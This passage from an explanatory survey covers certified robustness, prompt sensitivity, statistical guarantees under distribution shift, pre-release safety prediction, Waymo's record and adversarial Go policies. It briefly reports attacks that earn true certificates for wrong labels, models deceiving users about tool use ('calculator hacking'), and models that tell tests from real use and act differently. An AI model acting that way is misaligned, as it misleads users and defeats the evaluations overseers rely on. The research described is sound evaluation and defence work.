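A network certified only against tiny changes might still cope better with natural ones if its training made it less fragile in general. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five levels of severity. They measured the average certified radius, counting the radius as zero for any image the classifier got wrong.

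Smoothed classifiers did well on damage that varies sharply from pixel to pixel, such as noise, which resembles what they were trained on. They did badly on damage that varies smoothly across the picture, such as fog, frost and low contrast, where the average certified radius fell by 35% to 75%. Networks that other researchers had trained for ordinary robustness stayed accurate on the same pictures, so the pictures were not simply too hard. All the certificates were still true, but the average radius fell because the classifiers gave more wrong answers or had smaller majorities.

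Better training recovers part of the loss. Sun and colleagues added smooth distortions to the training pictures and improved the average certified radius on damaged pictures by 18.3% over other methods. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports that few elaborate training methods gained much on CIFAR-10-C over plain training with noise, although its own method helped. *GSmooth* improved accuracy on most of the kinds of damage tested. Certified training can therefore help with natural damage, but a larger certified radius on clean pictures is a poor predictor of whether it will.

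### True certificates for wrong answers

A wrong answer can be locally robust too. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited this in *Breaking certified defenses*. They searched for changes that were smooth and kept the balance of colours, so that the altered picture looked natural, but were large enough in total to put it far outside the certified radius of the original. They also required the network to give the same wrong class on noisy copies of the altered picture, so that the smoothing procedure would certify the wrong answer. In one case, a smoothed classifier classified a black swan as a hook.

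The table compares the average certified radii of natural pictures and the attack pictures. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | σ | Natural pictures | Attack pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

In three of these four settings, a person who trusted larger certificates more would have trusted the attack pictures more than the natural ones. Ghiasi and colleagues found a similar result for networks trained for interval bounds. When each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, they correctly classified and certified about 28% of natural pictures, and wrongly classified and certified about 33% of attack pictures.

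Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that the false-looking certificates were technically correct. It is a mistake to read a certificate as evidence that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the picture. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a classifier that gives every input the same class, and so is certified on every input despite being useless.

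### What robustness costs

The usual measure of progress is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| σ | Ordinary accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
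| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so ordinary accuracy falls. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues eased this trade-off by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, before classifying it. They could then use a strong existing classifier without retraining it, and they certified 71% accuracy at a radius of 0.5. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a classifier of this kind that gets 88.6% of ImageNet pictures right when no noise is added.

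Certification reduces ordinary accuracy more when every value may change at once. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per value, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 a network with about 94% accuracy on unaltered pictures and about 74% under a standard set of attacks. The same year, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues certified about 35% accuracy under such changes, with a network that got only about 53% of unaltered pictures right. A better attack could lower the 74% but not the certified 35%. However, a user who chose the certified network for that reason would have to accept errors on nearly half of unaltered pictures. Dolcetti and colleagues regard this loss of ordinary accuracy as a limit on practical adoption.

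Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. In 2019 one ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) says it is impractical to run large models that handle both pictures and text tens to hundreds of thousands of times per input. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replaced most of the sampling with calculation and cut the computation needed nearly tenfold. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) instead trains a substitute that needs less computation to imitate the certificate, and limits how often it wrongly approves an input on average. This gives up the guarantee for each picture, and the limit holds only for inputs like those used to set it.

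### Rewording a question

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so researchers test language models by changing the format or wording of a prompt while keeping its meaning. The reported effects range from large to small, partly because the studies measure different things.

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a few worked examples before each exam question and varied only the character separating the examples. Across 30 separators, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, varied by 18 to 29 percentage points for three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". The larger of two Llama models, nearly nine times the size of the other, was no more stable.

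Some of these effects may come from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. With the usual rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) likewise attributes much of the variation in accuracy to whether software could read the answer. These results suggest that models' ability to answer correctly is more stable than their scores, but inconsistent formatting is still a problem for a company whose software has to read the answers.

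Newer models' scores change less, on average, when the prompt style changes. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 questions from law school admission tests, using three prompt styles that ranged from a bare question to detailed instructions. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude between 97.8% and 98.0%.

A stable average can hide changes in individual answers. When people marked a sample of the answers Hua and colleagues collected, they found that for 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing a set of factual questions moved GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 38.3% to 37.4%, but the mismatch rate was 13.9%. Sadrieh (2026) found in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that about 54% of the variability for individual examples came from how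 a particular wording interacted with a particular example. Few wordings are good or bad for every question, so gains on some questions cancel losses on others in the average.

Logical rewording is harder for language models than paraphrase. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked each of 350 questions in five ways, for example by adding a double negative. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3%. If its errors had been independent and equally likely in every version, that figure would have been about 95%. Changing a sentence to the passive voice had almost no effect on accuracy. The larger GPT-5.4 got all five versions right for 86.6% of questions, and o4-mini, an older model built for reasoning, did so for 96.9%. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer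 fixed many of its errors with negation but made it answer "Cannot be determined" to valid inferences about "all" and "some", so its overall score stayed the same.

The evidence on whether making models larger solves the problem is mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity falls as models in a series grow, contrary to what Su and colleagues saw with separators. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports a small test in which five leading models kept the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded moral dilemmas. Even one changed verdict in ten, though a low rate for a conversation, is high for a safety rule.

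Operators also change the meaning of a model's standing instructions, which can shift its behaviour much further. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's rate of safe tool use ranged from 16% to 73% depending on those instructions, while Claude's ranged from 74% to 95%. A safety test run under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave under another.

### Certificates for language models

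Smoothing can work on text by hiding words instead of adding noise. Suppose a model has to decide whether a 20-word message is abusive. The system shows the model five randomly chosen words at a time and takes a majority vote over many selections. If an attacker replaces one word, a selection includes that word a quarter of the time, so the attacker can change at most 25% of the votes and cannot overturn a verdict with more than 75% support. With two replaced words, the verdict needs about 95% support to be safe, and with three, no certificate is possible.

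These certificates cover replaced words but not a message rewritten from scratch, and they suit tasks with only a few possible answers. *CluCERT* (2025) aims to enlarge the certified radius by first filtering the altered texts by meaning, and to reduce the computation needed to run a large model so many times.

Other certificates bound the probability of a bad output without relying on the idea of a small change. They differ mainly in which prompts they cover.

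| Method | What it bounds | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|
| *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds* | Chance of a harmful answer | One fixed prompt |
| *BEAVER* | Share of prompts that are risky | A stated collection of requests and attacks |
| *Lumos* | Chance of a failure such as a privacy leak | A distribution that the user defines |
| Domain certification | Chance of an off-topic answer | Every prompt |

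*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives rigorous limits that account for the randomness in a model's answers, and reports that the method works on leading models. But users rarely send the exact prompt that was certified.

*BEAVER* (2025) starts with bounds for single prompts, then draws 300 random prompts that each combine a request with an attack. It counts any prompt it cannot settle as not risky, so the result is a minimum for the true risk. *Lumos* (2025) gives a similar minimum for the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen-3, which has at least a 24% chance of revealing private information from emails under a certain distribution of hostile prompts. These minimums are sound predictions of failure, but a low one would not predict safety. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which certifies models from human-labelled data, warns against relying on such certificates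 alone when the stakes are high.

Domain certification, from *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025), is the only one of these methods whose guarantee holds for every prompt. Before the system releases an answer, it compares the main model's probability for that answer with the probability from a small second model trained only on the permitted subject. If the main model's probability is too much higher, the system rejects the answer. Because the second model isn't given the prompt, no wording can raise the chance of a given off-topic answer above a fixed limit. The guarantee only limits off-topic answers, so a medical chatbot can still recommend the wrong dose.

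### Is a small certificate worth having?

Supporters see a small certificate as a real prediction. Defences without proofs have repeatedly failed against new attacks, whereas a certificate covers every change within the radius, including those from attacks not yet invented. Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs no assumptions about how the network works inside, which is rare for a claim about a large neural network.

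Cullen and colleagues reply that the prediction is of little use to people defending a system. Defenders don't know whether an incoming input is clean or what the right answer is, so they can't tell a certificate for a correct label from one for a successful attack. Attackers have no reason to stay within the radius, and those who can see the certificates can use them to rule out places to search. Cullen and colleagues suspect that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security, especially for users who take the word "guarantee" literally.

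Both sides are right about the mathematics but disagree about which changes occur. For the image certificates, the sceptics have the better case. People could hardly see the alterations that made AlexNet classify pictures as ostriches, yet on a picture 224 pixels square these would have a distance of about 2.5, roughly eight times the certified radius of 0.32. So a certificate of this size does not cover every change that people can hardly see. Cohen and colleagues did certify radii of 3, but for only 12% of pictures.

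The case for certification is stronger where something outside the network limits how much the input can change. If a sticker can't be wider than the sign it is on, or a camera mount can't turn more than a few degrees, engineers can measure that limit and certify the network up to it. Cullen and colleagues want research to start from applications in this way. For language models, the corresponding limit would have to separate rewordings that preserve a request from those that change it, and no one has defined that difference precisely enough to use in a proof.

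## Distribution shift and statistical guarantees

Many guarantees for AI systems are statistical because nobody can list every way in which a system's inputs will change. These guarantees hold only while the inputs keep coming from the same population. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train or test a system and those it receives once deployed. It can make a statistical guarantee useless for predicting the system's behaviour, even though the theorem behind the guarantee is still true.

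### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a company uses data about city flats to build a program that estimates property prices, and customers then ask it about farms.

In label shift, the proportions of correct answers change, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. During a flu epidemic, more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms. A diagnostic program trained on data from a year when flu was rare will miss too many cases.

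In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. For example, a house with the same description sells for more after a property boom.

Engineers can often detect covariate shift from new inputs alone. To detect concept shift in a model that predicts house prices, they need recent sale prices, because the descriptions of the houses look the same as before. In many applications, the correct answers arrive late or never.

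### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will receive in use, and testers try n inputs drawn independently from that population. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So n tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

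After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a million times a day, that would mean 300 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the testers would need three million tests without a failure.

The tests also have to be independent. If someone writes 100 awkward requests and has a language model reword each one 100 times, the 10,000 prompts may give little more information than 100 tests, for which the limit is 3 in 100.

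### Generalization bounds

A generalization bound is an upper limit, with a stated confidence, on a model's average error on new inputs from the same population as the data. If developers finish a model before they look at the test data, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 tests and δ = 5%, the second term is 1.2 percentage points.

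A useful bound is much harder to get from the training data, because training selects a model that fits those particular examples. If training could have produced any of M models, the simplest bound replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ). A network with a million 32-bit weights could be any of 2^32,000,000 models. With a million training examples, the second term is 333 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 100%.

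Better bounds measure a network's complexity by something other than its number of weights. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 for a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits and has some randomness in its weights. Later bounds cover large language models, but only in compressed or quantized form. One holds for versions of Llama 2 with two bits per weight, but may not hold for the original models that people use.

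*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports bounds on the error of two small language models, measured in bits per token. For GPT-2 Small, random guessing has an error of 15.62 bits, equivalent to giving the correct next token a one in 50,000 chance. The proved bound is 14.84 bits, or one in 29,000, while the measured error is 7.37 bits, or about one in 165. With a smaller sample of data, the bound was worse than random guessing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) also calls meaningful bounds for language models notoriously hard to derive. For now, testing a model on new data predicts its error much more accurately than a theorem about its training does, as long as the data keep coming from the same population.

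### A margin around each answer

An average error rate doesn't tell users how far to trust a particular answer. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, gives each prediction a margin of error. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a common version called split conformal prediction. Here is how it works for a program that predicts taxi journey times.

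1. Train the program on some journeys, and set aside 99 others.
2. For each of the 99, work out how many minutes the prediction was off by.
3. Sort these errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is six minutes.
4. When the program predicts 20 minutes for a new journey, report a range of 14 to 26 minutes.

With n journeys set aside and a permitted failure rate α, the rule is to take the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here n is 99 and α is 0.1, so the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90.

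If every ordering of the new journey and the other 99 is equally likely, the range contains the true time with probability at least 90%. This is because the new journey's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds however bad the program is, although a bad program gets wide ranges.

The assumption in this argument is exchangeability. Random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution. In conformal prediction, each Z is an input together with its correct answer, and the list includes the new case. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although they are not independent. Journeys in a city where traffic gets steadily worse are not exchangeable, because the latest one tends to be the slowest.

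Even without shift, the 90% is an average over all journeys. If a tenth of journeys are at night, the range could be right for every daytime journey and wrong for every night-time one. No method can remove this limitation completely. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that, when inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees 90% for practically every individual input, whatever the population, must give ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

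### How much a shift can cost

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

Let P be the distribution of inputs in testing and Q the distribution in use. Suppose the labelling rule, which fixes the right answer for each input, has not changed. Let A be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. Then the test error is P(A) and the error in use is Q(A), and by definition these differ by at most TV(P, Q). Therefore

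error in use ≤ test error + TV(P, Q).

The same inequality holds for any measure of loss between 0 and 1. If the test error is 1% and the distance is 0.05, the error in use is at most 6%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes bounds of this type, which need a further term if the labelling rule changes too. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that, in conformal prediction, a range's probability of containing the right answer falls by at most the distance between the two distributions, measured here over inputs and answers together. If that distance is 0.05, a probability of 90% falls to no less than 85%.

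The bound allows for the worst case, in which the model is wrong on every input that has become more common. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls the bound over-pessimistic, because a given type of model may be unable to fail on such an arbitrary set of inputs. The distance can also be large when nothing important has changed. If a new camera leaves a faint mark in the corner of every picture, the probability of a mark goes from 0 to 1, so the distance is 1, its maximum, even if the model ignores the mark.

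A more serious problem is that people rarely know the distance. Before release, they have no inputs from real use to compare. Afterwards, they have only a sample, and *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) notes that total variation is hard to estimate from a sample. Two samples of long messages to a chatbot will have almost no messages in common even if both come from the same population, so comparing how often each message occurs is not a workable way to estimate the distance.

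Engineers can use a classifier to show that the distance between test inputs and inputs from real use is large. If a classifier trained to recognise test inputs flags 90% of them in fresh data but also flags 20% of the inputs from real use, the distance must be at least 0.7, the difference between the two rates. If the classifier can't separate the two kinds of input, the distance may still be large, because a better classifier might succeed. Engineers can therefore discover that a guarantee is no longer very informative, but they can't easily confirm that it still is.

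Some newer bounds use distances that ignore irrelevant changes. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) compares only how often the model's errors fall below each possible size before and after the shift. In one example, the total variation bound allows for a loss of 200 percentage points, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 100. The new bound still supports ranges that are right at least 90% of the time.

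### What reweighting recovers

If people know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can correct for it. Suppose 10% of the journeys set aside were at night, but 50% of the journeys in use are. Each journey set aside gets a weight equal to its group's share in use divided by its share in the set-aside data, which is 5 for night journeys and about 0.56 for daytime ones. The method then finds the error below which 90% of the total weight lies, instead of 90% of the journeys. The total also includes the new journey's own weight, with its unknown error treated as infinite. The weighted sample has the same mix as the new population, so the 90% guarantee holds again.

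Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. They created a covariate shift by sampling some test cases more often than others, and repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits of the data.

| Test data | Method | Ranges that contained the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Ordinary | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Ordinary | 82.2% |
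| Shifted | Weighted, weights known | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weighted, weights estimated | 91.0% |

Weighting reduces the effective sample size, which a common rule of thumb estimates as (Σw)² / Σw², where w runs over the weights. For 100 taxi journeys with the weights above, the estimate is 36, so the results vary more from one sample to another.

To estimate the weights, Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the original inputs from the shifted ones, and weighted each input by the classifier's odds that it was shifted. This requires a sample of inputs from real use, but not the correct answers for them. The method worked well with five input variables. However, one type of classifier was completely certain in about 2% of cases, which would have made the weight infinite, so they had to cap it. Estimating these weights for pictures or conversations is much harder.

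The method also fails for kinds of input that never occurred in the original data, because there are no examples to give more weight to. It assumes that the labelling rule is unchanged. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar correction for label shift. Correcting for both kinds of change at once would require knowing how the probability of every pair of input and answer had changed, which is rarely feasible.

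*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) handles slow drift without measuring it, by giving recent data more weight on a scale fixed in advance. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted method stayed close to the target. The paper's theorem limits the loss of coverage to a weighted sum of total variation distances, but using that limit as a guarantee requires assuming that the recent past resembles the present.

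Some corrections also handle shifts that the system itself causes. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses cases where new inputs depend on the training data, as when a model chooses which experiment to run next. These corrections again rely on knowing how the system makes that choice.

### New data for old tests

The best-known experiments on distribution shift come from image classification. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected 10,000 new pictures from the same photo-sharing site and had people check the labels in a similar way. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test, though those that did better on the old test generally still did better on the new one.

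In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the fall in accuracy to a statistical bias in how the pictures were chosen, which made the new set harder than intended. They estimated that this left only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point fall unexplained. The classifiers were therefore less brittle than they first appeared. But experts trying to reproduce a distribution had still shifted it enough to lower accuracy by several points, and another team had to work out how.

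WILDS, a collection that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, contains ten datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. In one, the task is to detect tumours in microscope images of tissue. A network with standard training correctly classified about 93% of new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but only about 70% of images from another hospital. If the labelling rule was the same, the total variation distance between the two sets of images was at least 0.23.

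In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary ImageNet test and more than two points on pixelated pictures. The researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and the test don't determine how the network will behave on other data. A statistical guarantee based on the ordinary test would be practically identical for all 50 networks, so it can't predict which of them will classify pixelated pictures accurately.

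All these networks are far weaker than current systems, so the figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy a modern model would lose. But underspecification can arise in networks of any strength whenever many possible models do equally well on the test.

### Predicting a model's behaviour before release

Test scores for language models predict other test scores quite well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that takes a few of a new model's benchmark scores and estimates the rest from the records of older models. For eight models from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-4.1, ten known scores predicted the remaining ones with median errors of 0.5 to 3.7 points. This saves testers money, but researchers choose the benchmark questions, so the method doesn't establish how a model will behave with its users.

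An instance-level predictor estimates whether a model will succeed on a particular task. In 2025 Lexin Zhou and colleagues rated questions on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge they require. They used a model's results on rated questions to predict whether it would answer a new one correctly, and were right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o. That figure is less impressive the more often the model succeeds, because always predicting success is right 80% of the time for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly. More usefully for deployment, the ratings had their largest advantage over other predictors on types of task missing from the predictor's training data.

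In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast misbehaviour in real use and then checked the forecasts. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

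When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories for which OpenAI also had older tests, built from prompts that had previously caused problems, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests.

It predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates did not change. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many.

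Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in users' requests. Williams and colleagues estimate that, with a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Users' requests had therefore not shifted very much between releases. A new feature could change those requests far more, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

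The predictions were somewhat less accurate with older conversations. They were wrong by an average factor of 2.44 with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private ones. Simulations can also miss rare failures. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Replaying real conversations also helps because recent models can often tell a test from real use and may behave differently when they do. Such a difference breaks the assumption that test cases are exchangeable with real ones. It also undermines what *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls evaluability, meaning whether a model's test results carry over to deployment.

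### 270 million miles and a construction site

Waymo's driverless taxis have a longer record in real use than most AI systems whose mistakes can kill. The company has published figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). By its count, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

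Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large advantage. They counted 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles of Waymo driving, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But the advantage varied a lot between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco.

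The overall figure therefore depends on where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash equally often in Phoenix and San Francisco. A fleet that drives 90% of its miles in Phoenix and 10% in San Francisco would crash 72% less often than human drivers. If the company reversed those shares, the figure would fall to 39%, even though the cars and the cities were the same. This is covariate shift, and anyone with separate figures for each city can correct for it by reweighting them to match the new shares.

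Reweighting would not have predicted two later incidents involving Waymo's cars. On November 5, 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Separately, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, having offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

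Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents, so they would not have changed its injury statistics. The regulator was concerned instead with how the cars behave around construction sites and emergency vehicles, situations that make up a small part of the miles driven. The 82% is an average, so a serious weakness in a rare situation hardly affects it.

Waymo also knew about the weakness. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier pause and corrective measures, and freeway rides had gradually resumed from late July. Any evidence Waymo had that the measures worked did not predict how the cars would behave at later closures. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a vehicle validated under certain conditions has to keep checking that those conditions still hold as it drives.

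The record is still good evidence that Waymo's cars will injure fewer people than human drivers on the kinds of street where they have driven most. But Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the current cars may differ from those that drove many of the 270 million miles.

### When an opponent chooses the inputs

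Some distribution shifts, such as road works in a self-driving car's path, are unintentional, but an opponent can deliberately search for the inputs that a system handles worst. Average performance can then be badly misleading, as it has been in the board game Go.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

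The adversary loses even to amateur Go players. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo does not detect in time. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help and beat several other superhuman programs with it.

KataGo learned by playing against itself and was strong against ordinary opponents. But an opponent who can steer the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges creates a new distribution, made up largely of KataGo's mistakes. The total variation distance from ordinary games is then close to 1, so an excellent record in ordinary games puts no useful limit on how often KataGo loses to this opponent. A certified radius would not have helped either, because it covers only small changes to an input, and the opponent wins with legal moves.

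Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was to add examples of the attack to the training games, which KataGo's developer had already begun doing. The defended program never lost to the original adversary. But after further training, which took 8% of the computation spent on the defence, the adversary won 92% of its games with a slight variation on the same attack. Another adversary exploited a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of its games against a version from December 2023.

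Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation beat it 81% of the time. Replacing KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a quite different design, did not remove the weakness either.

The defences did make attacks harder, especially when the program examined many positions per move. At 65,536 positions per move, the best attack on KataGo's May 2024 version won 56% of its games, and the last attacker from the nine rounds won 42%. Those are still high win rates against a superhuman player, and Tseng and colleagues point out that people find the different versions of the attack about equally easy to defend against.

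Defending a system against 100 known attacks does not justify using the rule of three to conclude that the next attack will probably fail. The next attacker can train against the finished defence, which none of the first 100 did, so the new attack is not exchangeable with the old ones, as the rule requires.

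## Proofs about effects on the world

Nearly all the guarantees so far concern a system's outputs, such as a label, a turn or a line of text. People who worry about advanced AI mostly want to know about effects, such as whether a virus spreads or a power grid stays up. A proof about effects has to include a mathematical model of the world. For example, a proof that McCarthy's control tower lands planes safely would have to model pilots and aircraft.

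### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed doing this for advanced AI in general. They call an approach "guaranteed safe AI" if it has these three parts. A world model describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model.

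In symbols, let a be an action, let W be a set of world models, and let S be the set of acceptable trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of states that the world passes through. The verifier tries to prove that

Pr_w(the trajectory after a is not in S) ≤ e for every w in W.

W contains many models because some things are hard to assign a probability to. For example, engineers can include both the possibility that a pedestrian steps into the road and the possibility that they don't, and require the action to be safe in either case, without guessing how likely each is. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour in particular, because they doubt anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and readable.

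A gatekeeper puts the proof to use.

1. The AI system proposes an action.
2. The verifier looks for a proof that the action meets the specification, or checks one that the AI supplies.
3. If the proof is valid, the gatekeeper lets the action through. If not, a simpler backup system takes over.
4. A run-time monitor compares what then happens with what the world model allows, and hands control to the backup if the two disagree.

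The verifier doesn't need to examine the network that proposed the action, so the network's hundreds of billions of weights don't matter. Software proofs already work this way. For example, the proof assistant that checked Claude's proofs about open-source libraries needed no information about Claude.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody understands ranks low as a world model. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. The top rank uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which is a proof short enough for people to read. Level 1 is ad hoc testing, and only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees.

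Their examples vary enormously in difficulty. In one, an AI translates programs from C into Rust, and the world model is little more than a list of permitted inputs and possible attacker actions. In another, a "climate agent" designs interventions that provably stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's claim

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had gone further the year before, arguing in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that such systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They describe a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones, and argue that provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage. The design software would release a molecule only with a proof that it was safe for people. Data centres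 would run only programs that came with a proof, and DNA synthesisers and drones would also need one to operate.

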